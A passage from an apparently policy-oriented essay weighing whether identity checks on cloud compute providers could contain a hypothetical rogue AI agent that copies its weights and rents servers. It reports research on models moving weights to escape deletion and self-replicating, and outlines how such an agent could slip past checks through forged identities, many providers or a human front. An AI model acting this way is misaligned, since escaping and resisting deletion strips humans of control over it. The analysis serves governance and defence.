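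Whether an agent would try to escape is a separate question. When it published its trends report, AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. *Signals in the Noise* cites later research in which models moved other models' weights to different servers to save them from deletion. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* suggests that current systems may still lack a lasting motive to replicate, and notes that a human could also deliberately release a self-replicating agent.

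### How much identity checks would help

The best argument for know-your-customer rules here is that an AI agent has to keep running somewhere. A human hacker can lose every server and try again next month, but an agent that loses every machine holding its weights is gone. If a cloud provider discovers that an agent is behind one account, the provider's records may lead it to the agent's other accounts, and it can close them all the same day.

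Heim and colleagues note that providers typically already hold details about customer organisations and the people in them. A KYC rule would make the names more reliable and ensure that even careless providers kept them.

A would have trouble knowing where to look, because a copy of D answering its own requests looks much like a small company's chatbot, and a provider can't normally read what its customers run. A would probably need a tip, perhaps from a developer that had discovered the theft of its weights or from the owner of a stolen card. Records would then be very useful, unless D had already moved elsewhere.

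Refusing D at sign-up is harder because D needs only one provider to accept it. Suppose D applies to a hundred providers and each has a 95 percent chance of turning it away. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. In practice they would not be independent, since a bad forgery might fail everywhere, and providers that shared warnings would be more likely to keep D out. But the calculation assumes that every provider checks its customers, and many providers and resellers have no duty to.

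If D rents one server, it can run only a limited number of copies there, and renting thousands of chips would take more money and attract more attention. A defender of KYC can reasonably argue that slowing D down would give people time to find it. That argument is weaker if D can make copies quickly. *The Closing Window* warns that authorities would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied a leaked model further. D could also break into machines, as the agents in the May test did, and no rule about renting would apply to those machines.

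### What a rule for AI agents would need

Nobody seems to have drafted a US rule specifically for AI agents that rent computing power. Egan and Heim came closest when they suggested that providers check that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. They also wanted providers to notice when a customer's use did not match its stated purpose, but they proposed full checks only for the largest customers.

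*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes stricter rules. Governments or an international body would require large providers to verify customers, record the AI projects those customers planned, and tie logs of all use to a unique identity. Providers would have to refuse unverified customers who wanted more than a certain amount of computing power, and regulators would inspect the providers' records. The proposal aims to control the training of advanced models, so its threshold would probably miss D as well. It would be much closer to what this case requires if the threshold were as low as one server and smaller providers were included.

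Such a rule would have to cover domestic customers too, but the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal concern foreign interests, and export law does not treat a rental in Virginia as an export. Neither would give the government much authority if D came from an American developer and rented an American server in an American's name. The Remote Access Security Act would not help, because it covers access by a "foreign person". Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

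Another approach is to identify the agents themselves. *AgentDID* (2026) proposes identities that agents could manage themselves and present to different systems without relying on a central provider. The paper acknowledges that agents created by other agents are hard to recognise and verify across systems. Companies already sell products that identify agents in more controlled settings. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Idira, a Palo Alto Networks platform launched in May 2026, which registers each agent, gives it credentials for a single task and cancels them when the task ends. In July, Entrust launched a programme to develop verifiable identities for agents and the humans they act for.

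These systems would help A recognise an honest agent. D would not disclose that it was an agent, so they would not stop it unless A also refused software without credentials. To do that, A would need a way to tell such software from a human customer. The organisation that deploys an agent also issues its permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that the other party learns which agent it is dealing with and what that agent can technically access, but the limits of the agent's authority and who pays for an unauthorised act are still left to contract.

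A workable rule would therefore have to make a human or company responsible for every account, however small, and for every agent that uses it. It would also have to apply to every reseller in the chain. A would need to suspend suspicious accounts within hours, because the 30 days that the 2024 proposal gave providers to drop a bad reseller would be far too long. Providers in other countries would need similar duties. The person in Ohio who rents a server for D would still pass every check, but would be legally responsible for what D did with it.
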